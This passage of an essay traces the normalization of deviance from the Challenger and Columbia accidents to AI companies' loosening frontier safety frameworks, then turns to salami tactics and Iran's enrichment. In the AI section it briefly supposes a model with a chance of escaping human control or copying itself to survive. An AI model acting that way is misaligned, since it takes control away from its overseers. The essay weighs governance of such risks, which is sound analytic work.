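1. Engineers find unexpected damage after a flight and treat it as a possible danger.
2. They investigate, using tests and calculations to find the cause and estimate how bad it could get.
3. They conclude that the seal can survive that much damage, and a formal review records it as an acceptable risk.
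4. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which makes the decision a precedent. Engineers compare the next damage with this new level, and no longer with the original design.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Vaughan explains that warnings that look obvious in hindsight were much less clear at the time. Some were mixed, because several clean flights followed a repair. Others seemed to have a freak cause, such as the cold of January 1985, which followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage became frequent, engineers saw it as routine and learned nothing new from it.

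She adds two conditions that kept the sequence going. First, NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself, so its budget depended on frequent launches, and engineers were used to compromises between safety, cost and schedule. One manager told her that he spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings". Second, information became shorter and more certain as it moved up through the reviews, so the people at the top had little reason to intervene. John Young, the chief astronaut, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

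The Challenger case is an example of people's standards actually shifting, which Volokh's small change tolerance could not provide. The booster engineers examined every damaged ring closely and still came to accept more damage, partly because of their own scientific tests. But they were insiders who had to make a decision before every launch. The public never heard about the rings, so it had no chance to get used to the damage.

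### Mistake or gamble

The Presidential Commission gave a harsher explanation, that managers knew about the danger and launched anyway. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice against launching "in order to accommodate a major customer". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the earlier decisions to Russian roulette. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes the commission's verdict a little more cautiously, as a finding that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

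Vaughan started out with much the same view. She was looking for an organisation that had broken rules, and she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that from the commission's report "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind when she checked three of the most controversial supposed violations and found that all three followed NASA's procedures. Feynman had been astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts, but the same words appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA required engineers to judge whether the risk that remained after all their tests was acceptable. Similarly, a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review, not a way to ignore a rule. She concluded that the accident was a mistake and not misconduct.

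The night before the launch is the best test of the two explanations. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C), and Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with NASA. They recommended not launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

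Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, though by Boisjoly's account no engineer had spoken in favour of it. The rings were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

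Much of this supports the commission. Apart from a reminder that badly cut rings had sealed in tests, Thiokol's only new reason to change its mind was its customer's displeasure. The burden of proof had also shifted. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to show "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the opposite of the usual practice. Lund admitted he had not noticed the reversal until days later.

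But the engineers' objections also support Vaughan. They took their limit of 53°F from the coldest earlier flight, the one with the blackened grease, rather than from the design, because they had no experience of anything colder. Even the people who tried to stop the launch were judging it by a standard that had already shifted. Boisjoly explained that test results for the first fraction of a second after ignition had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant circumstances like those of past flights. The engineers had agreed to every earlier step and objected only to a jump beyond them.

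Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site, argued from a fixed baseline. The motor was supposed to be qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, so he said NASA should not launch below 40 whatever anyone thought about soot. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was asinine. The written limit gave him a stronger argument than the engineers had, but the people who wanted to launch could still dispute which temperature it applied to.

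The evidence about temperature was also weaker that night than it needed to be. The two sides compared only flights with damaged rings, one of which, at 75°F, had soot as well. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, so the managers did not know the odds of damage when they decided to launch.

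Vaughan pushes her case too far in places. She criticises the commission for reporting that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had called the booster design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly, and also reports a 1979 memo in which he called Thiokol's view of the joint's adequacy "completely unacceptable". She also discounts Boisjoly's July 1985 memo warning of a catastrophe, because "catastrophe" was a standard NASA category covering over 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of "my honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and that phrase was not an official category. The commission also found one clear breach of procedure. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall had not done so.

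Some insiders never fully accepted the damage to the seals. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the slow work to fix them with the word "HELP!" By late 1985 he thought the company should stop shipping motors, and he told colleagues so, though "unfortunately, not to the right people". Like the students in the smoke-filled room, he behaved more calmly than he felt.

Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the commission's does, because engineers and managers made those decisions together and had tests to support them. The commission's account better fits the night before the launch, when the experts recognized the cold as a sudden change from earlier conditions and managers overruled them under pressure from a customer. The two explanations also overlap, since Feynman, who served on the commission, complained that each success led people to think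 "we can lower our standards a little bit", which describes a moving baseline.

### Columbia and the life of a shock

The disaster changed NASA for a while. Shuttles did not fly again until September 1988, after engineers had redesigned the joint. NASA (2013) described its own history as a pendulum that swings toward safety after failures and later swings back under pressure to cut costs.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, but the damage was slight each time, so technicians replaced the broken tiles and managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. Managers refused, in some cases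 because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels.

The official inquiry by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found "a pattern of acceptance" that tolerated foam strikes without enough engineering justification. The board wrote that managers had let the lessons of Challenger come "undone over time", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

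The Columbia inquiry's findings are not a fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, and Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how her ideas entered the inquiry. Still, the repeated foam strikes and the refused requests for photographs are facts that do not depend on her theory.

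The Challenger accident reset the baseline for O-ring damage, and the reset lasted because NASA redesigned the joint. It may never have reset the baseline for foam strikes, which continued while the shuttle kept flying. The seventeen years and 87 missions between Challenger and Columbia therefore don't show how long a shock resets a baseline. People learned about the part that had failed, but much less about the habit of treating survival as proof of safety. The Columbia board expected vigilance to fade again, so it recommended changes to NASA's organisation.

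Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which also had tight budgets and pressure to keep to schedules but kept flights safe. Controllers worked within earshot of each other, argued openly and belonged to a union. From the 1990s they also had a legal right to a say in new technology. At NASA, engineers in Utah fell silent after their managers decided, unaware that some people at the other two sites agreed with them. The two jobs differ in many other ways, including that controllers deal with aircraft that are already well understood. But the comparison suggests that a baseline is less likely to drift when people can object without much risk to themselves.

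### What counts as deviance in AI

NASA's engineers departed from standards set in advance, which allowed no hot gas on the rings and required a working backup for every critical part. Because they did so gradually, they did not see the transgression. But the standards were still in the files in 1986, and the members of the commission were outsiders who had not been through the years of small decisions. They were appalled when they compared the last flights with the original design.

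Growth in AI capability usually breaks no such standard. If nobody has declared that an AI system must not be able to write software on its own for a week, the first system that can do so does not deviate from any rule. "Normalization of deviance" therefore describes safety practice better than capability. A company that promises to complete certain tests before every release, then releases one model after another with the tests half finished, is repeating what NASA did. AI companies do have written standards, but whether they have kept to them is a separate question.

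People who apply the term to AI mostly use it in this narrower way. The security researcher Johann Rehberger's December 2025 essay, "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", is about organisations that come to trust AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, even though their output is unreliable. Each month that an unreliable agent runs without incident is comparable to a shuttle flight that returned safely. The programmer Simon Willison discussed the essay on his blog the same month. Willison (2025) had long worried that nobody would care about a known security weakness in these systems until it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

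Rehberger's comparison works because computer security already has a standard to deviate from, which is that a system should not act on unchecked input or output. The comparison is still a warning rather than a finding, because outsiders can rarely see how much unchecked work a company lets its agents do, whereas Vaughan had charts showing NASA's engineers accepting more damage from one flight to the next.

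*Living above the algorithm* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, comes closer to the broader argument about stigma. It uses the term "ethical normalisation" to describe how AI's ethical effects arise through routine use, as well as when an organisation first adopts it, as people stop noticing the moral questions. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so the concept could also cover growing capability. But it lacks the stated standard that made Vaughan's concept useful to investigators, who could measure how far practice had moved from it.

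Even a clear case of deviance may not produce the stigma that opponents of superintelligence want. The Challenger inquiry discredited particular managers and the way they made decisions, but it did not make human spaceflight shameful, and the shuttle flew again within three years.

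## How AI companies' risk baselines moved

NASA kept its original O-ring standard on file even as its practice departed from it, so investigators could later compare the two. AI companies write their own safety standards and can rewrite them. A company can therefore follow its rules at every release and still come to accept far more risk than it first said it would, either because it has changed the rules or because it judges each new model against models already on the market.

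### From capability threshold to release

Companies set out their standards in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks of their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how most of these frameworks work. (The forum is an association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A company first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable extreme harm. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology, which might help someone make a biological weapon. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as software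 that blocks dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further.

To make that decision, the company needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Many companies judge this partly by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds over a baseline. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a poison that library books already describe. The total risk of poisoning may be serious, but the chatbot adds little to it.

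The result of a risk comparison depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several that an AI company could use: what a person can do, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Unlike a baseline set at an earlier date, one based on the latest models changes with each release.

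### Twelve acceptable releases

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' frameworks and found that developers did not consistently state which kind they used. They warn that under a post-AI baseline each model may look safe enough while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable.

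An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company may release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the risk of the latest one. If the risk starts at 1 and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after twelve releases is

1.1¹² ≈ 3.1

The risk has more than tripled, and no release has broken the rule. If the company had instead capped risk at 10% above the original model's, the second release would already have failed, at 1.21 times the original model's risk.

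Measuring each increase in absolute terms slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add a tenth of the original risk, the total after twelve releases would be 2.2 times the original risk instead of 3.1 times. Releases may add less risk than they are allowed to, and better safeguards can make a new model less dangerous than the one it replaces.

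Under the 10% rule, this drift happens even if nobody gets used to the advances, because the latest model becomes the official standard. This closes the whole gap between the standard and the latest model at every release. In the earlier arithmetic about observers, standards rose because people got used to each advance, and they closed only half the gap each time. An auditor with a perfect memory who checked only whether the company had followed its rule would approve all twelve releases.

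### Clauses about competitors

Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, examined the moving baseline that worried them most, a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Three of the companies had added or widened a clause about them after the first version of their framework.

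| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: might lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: could adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
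| Google DeepMind | 2024: no such clause | February 2025: might make its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: removed that line, but might still relax security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones |

The other three companies set vaguer baselines. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives a "material uplift" beyond existing tools. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model, so a model could avoid it if a competitor's model would enable the same catastrophe.

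The companies attached conditions to these clauses. OpenAI said it would rigorously confirm the facts, announce any change, stay more protective than the competitor and act only if overall risk did not meaningfully rise. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the total risk and to press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

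A clause like this does not lower any safeguard by itself, but it changes what counts as a violation. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, releasing a dangerous model without the promised safeguards would have been a clear violation except in an extreme emergency. After October 2024, the company could have described the same release as following its policy. Critics would then have had to show that the competitor's safeguards were not weaker, which is much harder to explain to the public.

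### What a company would have to know

Williams and colleagues say a company would need to make three checks before lowering its safeguards on these grounds. They found that the frameworks did not explain how to carry out these checks.

A company would have to establish that the competitor's model had passed a capability threshold, which is difficult even for its own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and on tests that it can't compare with its own.

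The company would also have to find out whether the competitor's safeguards were weaker. Some precautions are confidential, and others leave no trace in how a model behaves. Companies in a race may also be inclined to judge their own safeguards more favorably than their competitors'.

Finally, the company would have to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The usual argument is that a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from the competitor. But the terrorist may not know which model is the most permissive, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using two models together. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach more people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could roughly double the danger.

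Even a company that got all three checks right could contribute to a decline in standards. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One developer might abandon a precaution, and the others might follow at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Or many companies might each make small reductions in their precautions, each defensible by itself, until the total risk was large. Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heated water. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, warns of a similar problem, which it calls "risk creep", and adds that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone.

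If safety precautions decline suddenly, critics can blame a particular company, although every follower can blame the one that moved first. In a gradual decline, no company has done anything much worse than the others, so Williams and colleagues expect public backlash to be "less immediate", though researchers, campaigners or journalists might still notice the trend, especially after an accident. This is close to the argument that small steps prevent a stigma, applied to safety precautions instead of capability. They offer it as a conjecture, without evidence so far.

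A court might be less forgiving than the public. A company that once wrote down a risk and guarded against it can't easily claim later that the harm was unforeseeable, so an old safety framework could become a fixed baseline even if the company objects. The company might also fail if it argues that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

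### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible approach in general. Companies can compare what people manage to do with and without a model more easily than they can calculate the likelihood of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and there is no long record of AI disasters to base an estimate on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one.

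Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, holds that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Because this rule allows no increase in danger, risk cannot build up over successive approvals, as it can when each new system is allowed to add a little. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

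AI companies' most important defence is that one firm's restraint may achieve little. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the whole concept of marginal risk on the grounds that it justifies unacceptable risks. The post initially reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each would account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three companies each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 99.2%, or about 89%. With two companies it is 0.9 × 96%, or about 86%, so the third company adds less than three percentage points.

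*marginal risk is bs* accepted that its original sum was too simple, but the commenter's numbers also show the problem with relying on marginal risk. Each of the three companies can treat the other two as given and truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points of risk, while together they will probably kill everyone. The commenter added that such a calculation ignores possible coordination. If all three companies stopped, they would remove the entire 89% risk. A company that makes the marginal argument therefore has reason to seek an agreement with its competitors, and whether it does so makes its sincerity easier to judge.

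### Anthropic's small changes, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Levels. It defined the third level partly by a large increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)", as quoted in *all the lab's ai safety plans 2025 edition*. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it reached a new level before it had adequate safeguards.

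The company then revised the policy three times in less than two years (Anthropic 2026). The most extensive revision, in October 2024, widened the clause about competitors, which was in a footnote. It also provided that if a model became able to copy itself and survive on its own, Anthropic would run further tests instead of automatically applying stricter safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

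Some changes tightened the company's policy and others loosened it. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. In May it amended another footnote so that its third-level security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only insiders working for a state. It also put the third-level safeguards into use that month.

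The missed deadline resembles the sequence Vaughan described at NASA, on a much smaller scale. Staff found a departure from the standard, judged that it posed minimal risk and adopted a looser standard. But Anthropic published the lapse and its reasons, whereas NASA's top-level reviewers saw only a one-page summary of the O-ring problem. A three-day delay in a test is also weak evidence of danger. The footnotes matter more because they reduced the company's commitments in the situations where those commitments would be hardest to keep.

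### Dropping the commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The new version no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by powerful states, are now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

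Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's main reason was the one in the commenter's calculation. The company argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that it had hoped evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models instead entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue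 strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Slower laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

Thresholds written in advance were supposed to provide the recognisable line that gradual progress lacks. Anthropic's experience suggests that a written threshold isn't enough if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and slow government action despite rapid advances in AI.

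Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasoning in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, part of the company's case was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The judgements were uncertain enough that this incentive could affect them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out having reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it liked.

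This is a serious objection to strict rules when whoever writes them also judges whether they apply. It is also a worrying admission, because it means the company expected a promise to distort its judgement of danger. Removing the promise reduces the temptation to misreport the risk, but also removes the consequence that made honest reporting hard for the company.

To compensate, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It has committed to acknowledging in them when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to obtain regulation.

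Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them conditional on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If its competitors can all make such a case themselves, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise covers a close race among careless developers, when a pause would hurt the company most.

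Williams and Freund thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments to act. They expected a much weaker reaction to a report that found the risk unacceptably high but justified the release anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. On balance, though, they preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

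### Whether the protest supports the argument

Version 3.0 seems to have drawn more protest than the earlier revisions, although there appears to be no systematic comparison of the reactions. The argument about small steps would predict this difference, since people objected to the rewrite after letting the footnotes pass.

Williams and Freund report that many people had taken Anthropic's commitment to pause as binding, and that the company had failed to correct them. Those people had evidently missed or discounted the October 2024 footnote, which was public and already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. In Volokh's terms, they had tolerated a small change because they paid it little attention, and their misunderstanding is better evidence of this than the volume of complaints.

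But the critics had not come to accept the change. They still used the 2023 promise as their standard, and they were dismayed when a larger change made them look at what they had missed. The episode therefore supports the claim that small steps escape notice, but counts against the claim that each step raises the level of risk people accept. It also shows why a written promise is useful, since critics could measure sixteen months of overlooked change against it.

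The two revisions differed in more than size. The footnote concerned a hypothetical emergency in the market, while version 3.0 removed the best-known commitment in the policy, and Anthropic announced it in a post explaining what had gone wrong. People can recognise a broken promise as a violation even when it is small. The protest was also largely about trust. Someone can believe that Anthropic went back on its word without thinking it shameful to build more powerful AI, so the complaints are not yet a stigma against the technology.

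Williams and Freund's own reaction gives the argument some support. They disliked version 3.0 at first and grew more positive as they studied it. One reason they gave was that the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. The earlier loosening had made the later one look smaller to two people who knew the policy well. They may simply have been right, since a promise with a large exception is worth less than it appears, and less is lost when it is dropped. But a company that wanted to abandon a commitment could expect less protest if it added an exception first.

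Anthropic did not restore the commitment after the protest. In April 2026, after comments from readers, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Later that month it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

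### Fixed dates and limits on the total

The simplest way to stop a baseline from moving is to fix it to a date. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which a company sets its standard of acceptable risk as of, say, 2023 and never adjusts it. In the invented example, a fixed baseline would have prevented the second release. The forum objects that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company keeping to an old standard could fall behind less careful competitors.

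Fixing the baseline to a date also does little good if the company uses it to assess a model's danger but not to set safeguards. When the forum wrote its report, Anthropic was using a fixed 2023 baseline to assess how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but could still relax the safeguards because of competitors. Such a company could correctly record that its model was dangerous by 2023 standards and still release it with weaker safeguards.

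Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they are using and to be more open about what drives the risk, which would be a small burden. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which no company can do alone. The forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to check. That would stop them from undercutting one another, though a developer that made no such promise could still lower the standard.

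A legal limit on total risk would address accumulation directly. If a regulator allowed the risk in the example to reach at most twice its starting level, the company could make seven releases of the permitted size. The eighth would clearly violate the limit (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though it would be no worse a step than the seventh. Nobody would have to rely on the public to notice how much the risk had grown in total.

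Such a limit requires somebody to add up the risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies tend to decide on each type of risk separately and often have no stated method for combining them. It isn't obvious how to add the danger of a biological attack to the erosion of public trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation a government agency, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Anthropic, in its policy, also favours having third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

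In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic shifted its focus from the risk of individual models to the speed of progress. On 19 October it announced that it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Although some of its standards were loosening, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October the company had met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early. In a securities filing of 10 November it declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

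Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Slower progress would give safeguards time to catch up. It would also give people more time to adjust to each advance, so if the argument about small steps is right, a well-paced industry would be even less likely to provoke a moral reaction.

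On 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause showed that a leading developer can voluntarily stop releasing models. But unless Anthropic ties the pause to a stated condition, it can resume releases without breaking any promise.

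## Iran's uranium enrichment as a capability built in small steps

Like AI, Iran's uranium enrichment was a capability that grew in steps small enough for others to tolerate. AI companies can rewrite the limits they set for themselves, whereas Iran had agreed to its nuclear limits with six world powers in 2015. Iran still exceeded those limits in stages, starting in 2019, while international inspectors measured by how much. Nobody used open military force to stop it until Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

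### Schelling's account of salami tactics

The classic account of salami tactics is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence* by Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy. Schelling illustrates the tactics with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, then goes a little deeper. Soon the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight.

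A government that threatens war has the same problem as the parents. The threat is believable against an invasion, but nobody starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across a border. The threat does not apply below some level of provocation, and usually neither side knows exactly what that level is. An opponent can start below it, call the trespass an accident if anyone objects, and go further if nobody does, so the defender repeatedly has to choose between accepting a small loss and starting a large war.

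Giving way also changes what the opponent expects. Schelling joked that if the United States let the Soviet Union have California and then fought with full force over Texas, the Soviets could sue for breach of promise. Accepting one step therefore moves the baseline for the next, as in the argument about AI, even if the defender resents every step.

Defenders look for a line that an opponent can't cross without being seen, so that they don't have to argue about degrees. Schelling wrote that honour and outrage "are not meant to be matters of degree", and that a country can call its homeland inviolable only if it knows exactly what it means by "homeland". Where no clear line exists, he thought a reputation for occasionally overreacting might help, because an opponent would be less sure that a small trespass was safe.

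Schelling also warned that salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that the camel's back "could stand only a finite weight". Small steps can add up to more than an opponent will tolerate, and the missile crisis of 1962 showed roughly where that limit was in Cuba.

### Small seizures of territory

Political scientists have since looked for these tactics in the historical record, mostly in disputes over land. Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state simply took territory, and 13 in which a public threat made another state hand it over. Since 1945 the figures are 82 and 2, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* Such a seizure is a *fait accompli*, which changes the situation first and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight over it.

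Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of the land seizures since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an awkwardly placed island or an unclear stretch of border. Ambiguity made it easier to gain something without a war, but the tactic is risky. His 2026 book covers 175 attempts at conquest, and Dartmouth's Dickey Center reports that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

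These numbers show that taking a small piece of territory often works. They are weaker evidence about taking many pieces in a row, because few states in the data repeatedly took territory from the same victim. Germany did so in the 1930s, and China did so to India around 1960.

Maass (2021) used a formal model in *Salami Tactics* to predict when a government would want to take repeated small gains from a rival. In the model, the rival accepts a loss if retaliating would harm it more than losing the influence it could expect to save, now and later. The tactic is therefore most attractive when retaliation would do the rival great harm, the change is hard to reverse, each gain is easy to take, the rival expects few further losses, and there is in fact more to gain.

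Richard Maass illustrates this with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810, President Madison's agents encouraged a rebellion around Baton Rouge, and Madison used the disorder to justify annexing the district. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson seized all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, supposedly without permission, and Spain, whose empire was collapsing, ceded Florida the next year. Maass chose this case and his other one, Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the conditions of his model, so they are more useful as illustrations than as tests. He adds that a state that seizes small pieces too often or too brazenly will seem to want everything, and its opponents may then accept large sacrifices to stop it.

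### How much work each percentage represents

Enriching uranium takes no land from anyone, and a state's progress looks smaller than it is because people describe it by the percentage of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7%. Most power reactors need about 5%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%, known as weapons-grade. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards.

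A plant that has enriched uranium to 5% uranium-235 has already removed most of the atoms it must remove to reach 90%, even though 5% looks close to the start on a scale from 0 to 100. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, the plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140 in total. To get from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 132 more.

Real plants lose some uranium-235, so engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes about 202 units when starting from natural uranium. Starting from 5% enriched uranium takes only 58, which means 71% of the work is already done at that level, and 97% is done at 60% enrichment.

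In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) puts the share of enrichment work done by 60% even higher, at 99%. He uses a target of 90% instead of 93%, and his numbers are consistent with a plant that leaves much more uranium-235 in its waste, which saves work but yields less bomb material. On either estimate, a country that stops at 60% has done almost all the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

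### Red lines before the agreement

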